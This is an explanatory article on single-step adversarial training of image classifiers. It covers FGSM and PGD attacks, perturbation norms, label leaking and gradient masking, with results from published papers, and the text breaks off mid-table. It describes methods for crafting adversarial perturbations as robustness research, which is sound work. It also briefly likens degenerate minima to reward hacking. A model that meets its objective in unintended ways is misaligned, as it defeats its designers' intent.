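# Single-step adversarial training: how robustness depends on the norm and size of the perturbation

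## What is single-step adversarial training, and how is a perturbation measured?

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier harder to fool. At every stage of training, it changes the inputs slightly so that the current classifier does badly on them, then adjusts the classifier's weights so that it labels the changed inputs correctly. Single-step adversarial training finds each change with one computation of the gradient of the loss, the error score that training reduces. The gradient gives, for each input value (for an image, each pixel value in each colour channel), the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.

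Single-step adversarial training is a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered by a small, deliberately chosen amount so that a classifier gets them wrong. The alteration is called the adversarial perturbation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) traced this weakness to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. In one demonstration, the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer after a shift of 0.007 in every pixel value, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record.

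A small perturbation can have a large effect even on a single linear unit, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size changes the output far less because its contributions cancel on average.

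### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as two nested problems:

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for a perturbation and L for the loss. S is the threat model, the set of perturbations that an attacker may use. The inner problem is an attack that looks for the permitted δ with the highest loss. The outer problem is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. If the loss stays small even at the true inner maximum, no permitted attack succeeds. A small loss at a weaker perturbation is only evidence of robustness, not a guarantee.

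Finding the true maximum is the computationally demanding part. The loss of a deep network is not concave in the input, so gradient ascent can stop at a lower, local maximum. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that computing the optimal perturbation is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. They add that the maximum is inside the average over training examples, so each example needs its own solution. These solutions also become outdated, since each weight update changes the loss that the attack has to maximize.

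### Three ways to measure a perturbation

The usual threat model is a ball containing all perturbations whose length is at most ε. Its contents depend on the norm, which is the rule for measuring length.

- L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate. With two coordinates the ball is a square, with three a cube. An attacker may change every pixel value at once, each by up to ε.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ball is a disc or a sphere, and a large change to one coordinate leaves less for the others.
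- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. The ball is a diamond, or in three dimensions an octahedron, with its tips on the axes. The attacker has a fixed total to spend and can put all of it on one pixel value.

All three belong to one family. For p from 1 upwards, the Lp norm is (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), and L∞ is its limit as p grows.

L∞ is the most common norm in this literature, partly because digital images have limited precision. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should ignore any change too small for the sensor or file format to record, which limits the change to each coordinate separately. L∞ perturbation sizes are therefore often given in pixel levels. When pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, 8/255 means eight levels out of a range of 255. Some papers omit the denominator, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) do in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, where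 the same size is written ε = 8.

### From the inner maximum to a single step

Single-step training makes the hard inner problem easy by approximating the loss near the input as its current value plus g·δ. Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the dot means multiply coordinate by coordinate and add the results. The attack then maximises g·δ over all δ with Lp norm at most ε.

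Hölder's inequality settles how large that product can get. Take the number q that satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. Then g·δ is at most ‖g‖_q·‖δ‖_p, which is at most ε‖g‖_q. To reach the bound, each δᵢ must have the same sign as gᵢ, and |δᵢ|^p must be proportional to |gᵢ|^q. That makes |δᵢ| proportional to |gᵢ|^(q/p), and q/p equals q − 1. Scaling the result to length ε gives

δ = ε·sign(g)·(|g|/‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

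where the sign, absolute value and power apply to each coordinate separately. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, obtained this formula with a Lagrange multiplier, and Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, build a training method on it for p of 2 and above.

At p = ∞, q is 1 and the exponent is 0, so the perturbation depends only on the signs of the slopes: δ = ε·sign(g). This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It moves every coordinate with a non-zero slope by the full ε and lands on a corner of the cube. At p = 2, the exponent is 1 and δ is the gradient rescaled to length ε.

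The case p = 1 is a limit, because q becomes infinite. All the change goes to the coordinate with the largest absolute slope, with the same sign as that slope. (Lyu and colleagues' formula for this case omits both the sign and the absolute value.) If several coordinates tie for the largest absolute slope, the limit in Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, divides the budget equally among them.

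The table shows these differences for an example gradient with four coordinates, g = (3, 1, 0.5, 0.1). The row for p = 4 shows a case between L2 and L∞.

| Norm of the bound | Perturbation δ | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | ε·(1, 1, 1, 1) | 4.6ε |
| L4 | ε·(0.93, 0.65, 0.51, 0.30) | 3.7ε |
| L2 | ε·(0.94, 0.31, 0.16, 0.03) | 3.2ε |
| L1 | ε·(1, 0, 0, 0) | 3ε |

The last column is ε‖g‖_q in each case. FGSM changes the fourth coordinate, whose slope is 0.1, by as much as the first, whose slope is thirty times as steep. Under an L∞ bound this has no downside, because changing one coordinate doesn't reduce how much another can change.

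Lyu and colleagues also substitute the maximising δ into the training objective. To first order, single-step adversarial training then minimises the ordinary loss plus ε‖g‖_q, which penalises steep gradients. The attack's norm determines how steepness is measured, so training against L∞ attacks penalises the sum of the absolute values of all the slopes, while training against L1 attacks penalises only the steepest slope.

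For logistic regression, FGSM's linear approximation still yields the worst perturbation in the L∞ ball, because the loss depends on the input only through one weighted sum and always rises in the same direction. When Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM on a logistic regression model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% at ε = 0.25. FGSM is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation for a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion show that it is sure to do so if the gradient is constant throughout the ball. If the gradient changes direction inside the ball, the single step can miss much worse perturbations, and training on such steps can end in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) also notes that FGSM was designed to be fast and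 does not look for the smallest perturbation that works.

### Equal ε, unequal sizes

L∞ attacks appear strongest in the table above and L1 attacks weakest, in large part because all of them are given the same ε. For the same ε, the L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, which lies inside the L∞ ball, and the gaps widen with the number of coordinates. The FGSM step in the example moves four coordinates by ε each, so its Euclidean length is 2ε. An L2 attack with a limit of 2ε would have a predicted rise of 6.4ε, compared with 4.6ε for FGSM.

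An FGSM step of size ε on an input with d coordinates has L2 length ε√d and L1 length εd. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. The table converts three L∞ sizes from the literature.

| Images | Coordinates | L∞ size | L2 length of the FGSM step | L1 length of the FGSM step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.25 | 7.0 | 196 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96 |
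| ImageNet | about 150,000 | 2/255 | about 3.0 | about 1,180 |

These lengths are upper limits because attacks on images usually clip pixel values to the valid range from 0 to 1 after the step, which shortens the perturbation a little.

An L2 attack of size 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, spread evenly, would change each value by about 0.14 of a pixel level. In their opening comparison, Mehouachi and Jabari set L∞ training at 8/255 beside L2 training at 32/255. The L2 bound is four times as large numerically, but an L∞ perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 is about fourteen times longer in Euclidean length. Sizes must be converted this way before asking whether robustness in one norm carries over to another.

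Mehouachi and Jabari give the greatest L2 length of an Lp perturbation, for p of 2 or more, as ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p), which increases smoothly with p. With ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this length is 0.03 for p = 2, 0.23 for p = 4 and 1.35 for p = 32. Changing p while holding ε fixed therefore changes the attack's strength as well as its shape.

The formula for p = 1 puts the whole budget on one coordinate, but a pixel value between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1. A strong L1 attack on images with a budget of 96 therefore has to spread the change over many coordinates.

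### Multi-step attacks and the usual test images

Researchers test a classifier's robustness with attacks stronger than a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient g after each. For an L∞ bound, every step adds α·sign(g), with α smaller than ε. If the total perturbation leaves the ball, the attack projects it back to the nearest permitted point, which in L∞ means clipping each coordinate to between −ε and ε. Roth and colleagues write the procedure for any p, replacing sign(g) with the single-step formula for that p.

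PGD is still an approximation, but decent evidence suggests it is a good one. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses were close together, without extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

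PGD-50-10 is PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts, which takes 500 gradient computations per image. *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) used it with steps of 2/255 to test models at ε = 8/255. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, combines several attacks and needs no manual tuning.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a named attack of a stated norm and size. Robust accuracy depends on the attack. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), a CIFAR-10 model trained with single-step FGSM had a robust accuracy of 42.5% under 50-step PGD and 37.3% under AutoAttack.

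Five image collections supply most of the evidence:

- MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, nearly black and white, which is why attacks on it can use sizes as large as 0.25.
- CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in ten classes.
- CIFAR-100 has images of the same format in a hundred classes.
- SVHN has photographs of house-number digits, also 32 pixels square.
- ImageNet, in its usual version, has much larger photographs in a thousand classes.

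### One step against ten

The computation needed for adversarial training is easiest to measure by counting gradients. Ordinary training computes one gradient per example, for the weights. Single-step training computes two, one for the perturbation and one for the weights, so an epoch (one pass through the training data) takes as much computation as two ordinary epochs, as Wong and colleagues note. Ten-step PGD training computes eleven, ten for the perturbation and one for the weights, which is five and a half times as many as single-step training.

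Measured training times differ by a similar factor. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with the same network took 1,996 seconds with FGSM and 6,954 seconds with PGD, about 3.5 times as long. Wong and colleagues reported about 12 minutes for a single-step run that started each perturbation from a random point (FGSM-RS), and 69 minutes for seven-step PGD training with the same speed-up techniques.

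## What does training on a mix of clean and perturbed examples achieve?

Goodfellow and colleagues did not train on perturbed images alone. They used both versions of every image and minimised a weighted average of the two losses:

α·L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·L(θ, x + ε·sign(g), y)

Here g is again the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and α is the weight on the clean image. The researchers set α to 0.5 and tried no other value because this first guess worked well. They recomputed every perturbation using the current weights, so the network could not memorise a fixed set of altered images.

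### Error rates on MNIST

The main test used a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. After ordinary training, FGSM at ε = 0.25 made it misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test images. Training on the mix reduced this to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4%.

Perturbations computed on the ordinary network caused slightly more errors in the adversarially trained network (19.6%) than perturbations computed on the trained network itself. This is odd, because an attack that uses a network's own gradients should do more damage than one that uses another network's. The gap is small, but it may be a sign that the trained network's gradients had become less useful for finding perturbations that fool it.

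Training with random noise gave almost no protection. Networks trained with ±0.25 added at random to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, and those trained with noise drawn uniformly from −0.25 to 0.25 misclassified 90.4%. The noise mostly cancels out, as it does in a linear unit, so most noisy images are no harder to classify than clean ones.

Training on the mix also reduced errors on clean images. The error rate of a network with 240 units per layer fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A network with 1,600 units per layer overfitted under ordinary training and had an error rate of 1.14%, but averaged 0.78% over five runs with the mix. On this small dataset, adversarial training worked partly as a regulariser, a constraint that reduces overfitting.

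### Logistic regression worked through

Logistic regression shows exactly what the mixed loss rewards. The model computes a score w·x + b and uses the score's sign to predict the label y, which is +1 or −1. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w·x + b) is the margin. The margin is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows as the model becomes more confident in that correct prediction.

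A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ). Under an L∞ bound, the most harmful choice is δ = −yε·sign(w), which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. With α = 0.5, the mixed loss is then exactly

½·log(1 + e^(−m)) + ½·log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

(Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for the perturbed term is correct only for y = +1.) *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) gives the general form for an attack bounded in Lp, which replaces ‖w‖₁ with ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

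The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles L1 weight decay, a standard regulariser that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss. Weight decay adds the same amount whatever an example's margin, but here ε‖w‖₁ is inside the logarithm with the margin, so its effect depends on the margin. If ε‖w‖₁ is 2, the perturbation raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31 for an example with a margin of 1, but by only 0.0003 for an example with a margin of 10.

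Goodfellow and colleagues saw a large practical difference between adversarial training and L1 weight decay. Their maxout networks trained well on perturbations of size 0.25, but an L1 weight decay coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer left them stuck at more than 5% training error. Smaller coefficients allowed training to proceed but did not reduce overfitting.

Huang and colleagues found that training only on perturbed examples can also give logistic regression a finite solution when a straight boundary separates two classes perfectly. Ordinary logistic regression has no finite solution in this case, because scaling up the weights w always lowers the loss. With perturbed examples, scaling up w also scales up ε‖w‖_q. If the gap between the classes is narrower than 2ε, the attack can push at least one example across the boundary. That example's loss grows as the weights are scaled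 up, so the best weights are finite.

### A penalty on the gradient

For a deep network, the linear approximation again gives a rise in loss of about ε‖g‖_q, so the mixed loss becomes

α·L + (1 − α)·(L + ε‖g‖_q) = L + (1 − α)·ε‖g‖_q

where L is the clean loss. With α = 0.5, the penalty is (ε/2)‖g‖_q. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove this equivalence for small ε. The attack's norm fixes the type of penalty, as it does without mixing: L1 for FGSM, L2 for L2 attacks. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun had proposed the L2 penalty in 1991 under the name double backpropagation.

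The penalty's strength depends on the perturbation size ε only through the product (1 − α)ε. To first order, an even mix at size ε is the same as training only on perturbed images at size ε/2, so any advantage of mixing over using a smaller perturbation must come from the curvature of the loss.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the equivalence between gradient penalties and single-step adversarial training with six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They trained some networks with explicit gradient penalties and others on an even mix of clean and single-step perturbed images, at many strengths. Each penalty and its matching attack gave nearly the same accuracy, vulnerability and average gradient norm at each strength. Seven-step PGD training gave much the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The L1 and L2 gradient norms were also nearly proportional to each other,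 so penalising one rather than the other made little difference in these networks.

The same work corrects the earlier estimate that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs d. Standard initialisation makes the weights shrink as 1/√d, so vulnerability grows only in proportion to √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked this by enlarging CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 pixels a side and training with multi-step PGD. Gradient norms still grew with √d after training, though stronger adversarial training slowed this growth and eventually removed it. During training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, so penalising large gradients at the training points does not guarantee small gradients elsewhere.

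The training code doesn't need to compute the penalty. It perturbs the image, holds the perturbation fixed and updates the weights as it would for an ordinary image. Huang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this gives the right derivative if the perturbation is the true worst case. FGSM isn't guaranteed to find the worst case in a deep network, so the proof doesn't cover most uses of it. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried perturbations that training could differentiate through, such as small rotations of the input. These regularised the network less well than FGSM did, perhaps because they were easier to resist.

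### Where the approximation fails

The linear estimate can be wrong even when the attack is optimal. In the logistic example with a margin of 1 and ε‖w‖₁ = 2, the estimated rise in loss is 0.54, but the actual rise is 1. When ε‖w‖₁ is 0.2, the estimate is 0.054 and the actual rise is 0.058. The estimate is always too low because it uses the slope at the clean point, and the logistic loss curves upwards.

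Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate for perturbations of finite size. Their CIFAR-10 experiments suggested that these terms do not dominate, but the test attacks changed each pixel value by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 levels out of 255. The usual benchmark size of 8/255 is about six times larger, so the experiments are weak evidence about what happens at that size.

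ImageNet results from Kurakin and colleagues show that the linear approximation of the loss fails for large steps. When they attacked an ordinary network with single steps of increasing size, accuracy was 30.8% at size 2, 27.2% at sizes 4 and 8, and 29.5% at size 16. If the loss had kept rising linearly, the largest step would have reduced accuracy the most.

The breakdown can be far more severe in a network where single-step training has caused catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) measured FGSM accuracy on such networks at many perturbation sizes. In its example, accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. A small gradient penalty at the clean image is weak evidence of robustness when the loss peaks a short distance away.

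### The ImageNet algorithm

Kurakin and colleagues adapted the mix to ImageNet and to Inception v3, a much larger network than the ones used for MNIST. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 32 images.
2. For 16 of them, find the class to which the current network assigns the lowest probability.
3. Draw a perturbation size for each of the 16 at random, up to 16 pixel levels, since a fixed size gave robustness only to that size.
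4. Compute the gradient h of the loss with the least likely class as the label, and add −ε·sign(h) to the image. This makes the wrong class more probable.
5. Put the 16 perturbed images in place of their originals and leave the other 16 images clean.
6. Update the weights once on the whole batch, with the loss below.

Loss = [ sum of clean losses + λ·(sum of perturbed losses) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

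In this formula, m is the batch size, k is the number of perturbed images, and λ is the relative weight of each perturbed image. With m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, the denominator is 20.8 and the perturbed images have 4.8/20.8, or 23%, of the total weight. This corresponds to an α of about 0.77 in the original mix. Because the perturbed images replace clean ones, each step needs 32 gradients for the weights and 16 for the attack, 50% more than ordinary training.

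The least-likely-class attack does not use the true label because FGSM can reveal it to the network, an effect known as label leaking. Using the least likely class instead slightly changes the gradient penalty. To first order, the attack changes the loss on the true label by −ε g·sign(h), where g and h are the input gradients of the loss on the true label and on the least likely class. This change is at most ε‖g‖₁, the increase under FGSM, and equals it only if g and h have opposite signs in every coordinate where g is non-zero.

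Clean and perturbed images have to share a batch because of batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values by their mean and variance over the current batch. The researchers found that including both kinds of image in each batch was important for success at ImageNet scale. This is likely because in separate batches they would be normalised with different means and variances, so the network would in effect process them differently.

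They also trained on only clean images for the first 10,000 steps, mainly so that many experiments could start from the same partly trained network. Waiting longer to add perturbed images, up to 40,000 steps, reduced accuracy on large perturbations by as much as 4%.

The results below are top-1 accuracies, the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is correct. The researchers tested with the same single-step, least-likely-class attack they used in training. Perturbation sizes are in pixel levels.

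| Network | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Inception v3 | mixed | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Deeper version | ordinary | 78.7% | 33.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| Deeper version | mixed | 78.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 74.4% |

At perturbation size 8, mixed training raised accuracy on perturbed examples from 27.2% to 74.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. It protected against single-step attacks but not iterative ones.

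Training on the mix lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet but raised it on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the mix acts as a regulariser, which helps a network that overfits a small dataset but can hurt one that still makes many errors on its own training images, as ImageNet networks of the time did. Among the other regularisers used with the mix, turning off dropout or label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels) improved accuracy on perturbed images by 1 to 1.5% and reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.5%, while weakening weight decay made both worse.

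The choice of single-step attack also mattered. After 90,000 training steps, training on examples perturbed towards the least likely class or a random class worked best overall. Both did better than perturbations scaled by the gradient's L2 norm and random noise, which again gave no protection. Training on FGSM with the predicted label instead of the true one barely helped, giving 42.0% accuracy against FGSM at size 4, compared with 39.0% for ordinary training. This is hard to reconcile with the high accuracy after training on FGSM with the true label, since the two labels agree on about three images in four.

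### Larger networks

Adding two blocks of layers improved the results slightly (lower half of the table). Mixed training lowered the deeper network's clean accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 for the shallower one, and the deeper network was 1.1 points more accurate on perturbations of size 8.

Changing depth changes several things at once, so Kurakin and colleagues also varied width alone, from half to twice the usual number of filters in each convolution. They divided accuracy on perturbed images by clean accuracy so that a general gain in accuracy would not be mistaken for robustness. After ordinary training, this ratio was highest at an intermediate width. After mixed training, the ratio for single-step attacks rose steadily with width and approached 1 at double width. The ratio for iterative attacks also tended to rise, but never came near 1.

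Goodfellow and colleagues had already given a reason to expect that more capacity would help. A linear model cannot be constant around each training point and still have different outputs at different points, but a network with a hidden layer can represent such a function if it has enough units, though training is not guaranteed to find it.

### Mixing compared with perturbed images only

In an appendix, Kurakin and colleagues varied the number of perturbed images per batch from none to all 32. They used the single-step, least-likely-class attack for both training and testing.

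| Perturbed images out of 32 | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 31.5% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 71.7% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 73.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 73.0% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 73.4% | 75.9% | 75.8% |

Four perturbed images per batch produced most of the gain in robustness without reducing clean accuracy. If the weight of 0.3 applied here too, those four images contributed only about 4% of the loss. Going from 16 to 32 perturbed images lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 points and barely improved robustness to this attack. These results clearly support mixing clean and perturbed images for ImageNet and single-step attacks.

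Huang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion on smaller datasets. They trained only on perturbed images, using single steps bounded in L2, and compared the result with Goodfellow and colleagues' mix of clean and perturbed images. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under a single-step L2 attack of size 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and network | Mix: clean | Mix: attacked | Perturbed only: clean | Perturbed only: attacked |
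|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 99.1% | 84.4% | 99.0% | 86.7% |
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.4% | 90.7% | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 85.6% | 74.5% | 86.4% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-10, with batch normalisation | 88.6% | 77.5% | 89.0% | 78.5% |

Training on perturbed images alone gave better accuracy under attack in every row, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of mixing. The mixed method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, normally uses sign steps, while the perturbed-only method was trained with L2 steps and tested against an L2 attack. The perturbed-only method also did better under a sign attack, but by smaller margins. Regardless, the first-order analysis predicts an advantage for perturbed images alone at equal ε, because the gradient penalty is then twice as strong as in an even mix.

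The attack was also weak. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network with batch normalisation and no adversarial training kept 74.7% accuracy under it, slightly more than a network trained on the mix without batch normalisation. A difference of one or two points under such an attack is weak evidence about true robustness.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent single-step methods have largely dropped the original mix of clean and perturbed examples. Teymourian and colleagues, for example, update the weights on perturbed images only, and preserve clean accuracy by varying the step size instead of adding a clean loss term.

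Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, applies the classification loss only to the clean images and adds two terms that penalise differences between the network's raw class scores on the clean and perturbed versions. The first is the squared difference for each image, and the second is the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of differences across the batch. As Pan notes, the squared difference estimates how fast the scores change along the perturbation, which makes the method closely related to the gradient penalty.

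Pan's method, which trains on both clean and perturbed images, reaches 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 37.28% for plain FGSM training. The clean images explain only part of this gain, because the method also resets the weights to a running average when robustness drops. Without the resets, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. Including clean images also makes training slower. Each update needs three forward passes, and a full run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest methods that need two passes.

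Explicit mixing is now used mostly outside single-step benchmarks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses the original formula with α = 0.5 to make toy models robust to a gradient-based L2 attack. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) applies multi-step PGD only to selected images. It adds a weighted clean loss over the whole batch to preserve clean accuracy and stabilise training.

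*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains over a range of perturbation sizes and includes clean images with a set probability. On CIFAR-10, doubling the sampling weight of clean images raised clean accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% in the smaller of the two networks tested and from 94.2% to 94.6% in the larger. Robust accuracy at perturbation size 8/255 rose from 43.5% to 44.9% in the smaller network but fell from 48.3% to 46.6% in the larger.

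## Why can a model resist single-step attacks and fail against iterative ones?

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on a mix of clean and perturbed images, and it kept about 74% accuracy under single-step attacks. They then tried the iterative least-likely-class attack, which repeats the step used in training but changes each pixel value by one level at a time and clips the total change to ε. At ε = 8, the attack took ten steps and cut accuracy to 3.0%, barely above the 1.8% of an ordinary network.

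| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, least likely class | ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least likely class | mixed | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative | mixed | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

The basic iterative attack takes steps of the same length, but each one raises the loss on the true label. Under this attack, mixed training left the network slightly less accurate than ordinary training at every size. The researchers also added iterative examples to the training batches, which took a lot of computation, gave no robustness and significantly lowered clean accuracy. They suspected that much larger networks might be necessary.

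Results were somewhat reassuring for black-box attacks, where the attacker can't see the network's weights and has to compute perturbations on another network. (In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access.) Of the iterative least-likely-class examples that fooled one Inception v3 network at perturbation size 16, only 13% to 15% also fooled a second Inception v3 network, compared with 56% to 58% of FGSM examples. The strongest attacks seemed to transfer badly, which would give indirect protection. But all the networks in this comparison had ordinary training, and later tests on adversarially trained networks gave different results.

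### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones (88.7% against 76.6% at perturbation size 8). An attack that raises accuracy can't be measuring robustness. The researchers called the increase label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and they believe the perturbation is so simple and predictable that a network can learn to recognise it and recover the label.

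In logistic regression, the FGSM perturbation can reveal an image's label. The perturbation is −yε·sign(w), so FGSM subtracts the same pattern from every image in one class and adds it to every image in the other. A classifier flexible enough to detect the pattern could infer the label from whether the pattern was added or subtracted, and ignore the original image.

Label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. A network trained and tested on least-likely-class steps had 73.4% accuracy at size 8 and 77.3% on clean images. Label leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. Kurakin and colleagues found that the MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues also leaked labels, but only 79 out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3, which nobody had noticed because the attack caused so many other errors.

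Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found the same effect in a network that had never trained on perturbations computed from the true label. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with least-likely-class steps of up to 16 levels. It had 92.3% accuracy on clean images, 95.2% under FGSM of size 16, and 9.2% under iterative FGSM of size 4. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) reports a similar result with attacks of size 8. The network had 92.6% accuracy on clean images, 97.9% under FGSM, and 0.0% under a seven-step attack.

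Na and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss. They compared the input gradient at each clean image with the gradient at its FGSM version. In an adversarially trained 20-layer network, the average correlation between the two was slightly negative for perturbation sizes between 1 and 3 levels. At those sizes, moving further in the original direction lowers the loss, so a larger perturbation can make the network more accurate.

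This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since it comes from 128 images and the correlations were only slightly negative. The true label also still mattered at test time, since the 110-layer network scored 90.7% under least-likely-class steps of size 16, a little below its clean accuracy. But a network can evidently do better under FGSM without seeing labels encoded in its training perturbations, so the bent loss surface is a more general explanation than a learned code.

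### How training can weaken its own attack

The bending has a simple cause. Single-step training computes each perturbation from the network's current weights, so the weights determine both how well the network copes with the attack and how strong the attack is. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that a sufficiently flexible network can therefore reach a low training loss in two very different ways:

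- No permitted perturbation causes a high loss, so the network is robust.
- Harmful perturbations exist, but the loss curves so sharply near each image that a single gradient step misses them.

Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, where a system meets its formal objective in a way the designer didn't intend. It is an instance of gradient masking, in which harmful perturbations still exist but the model's gradients are a poor guide for finding them.

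An example with a single input value shows the mechanism. Let t be the perturbation divided by ε, so it runs from −1 to 1, and suppose the loss is 2 + t − 2t³. At the clean input, the loss is 2 and the slope is positive, so FGSM moves to t = 1, where the loss is 1. The worst perturbation is at t = −1, where the loss is 3. During training, the FGSM example would have a lower loss than the clean input, but the classifier would still be vulnerable.

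An iterative attack can also fail here if it starts from the clean input. It climbs to a small peak at t ≈ 0.41, where the loss is 2.27, and stops. If it starts from a random point below t = −0.41, it reaches the worst perturbation, at t = −1. About 30% of random starts are in that range, so ten restarts find the worst perturbation about 97% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for this bending in Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception v3. On 1,000 test images, a single-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached in an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% in the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

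The loss was steeper around the images in the adversarially trained network, with an average gradient norm of 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary one. The linear approximation predicts the opposite, because to first order single-step training penalises steep gradients.

### Transferred attacks and a random first step

If a network's gradients at an image are misleading, an attacker can compute them on another network or at a nearby point. Tramèr and colleagues computed single-step perturbations on several ImageNet networks and applied them to the others. They also devised an attack that first moves every pixel value up or down at random by ε/2, then computes one gradient and takes a sign step of length ε/2. The random move takes the attack away from the sharp curvature next to the image.

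The table gives error rates for least-likely-class attacks of size 16/256, so higher numbers mean a more successful attack.

| Network | Training | Own single step | Best transferred step | Random, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ordinary | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
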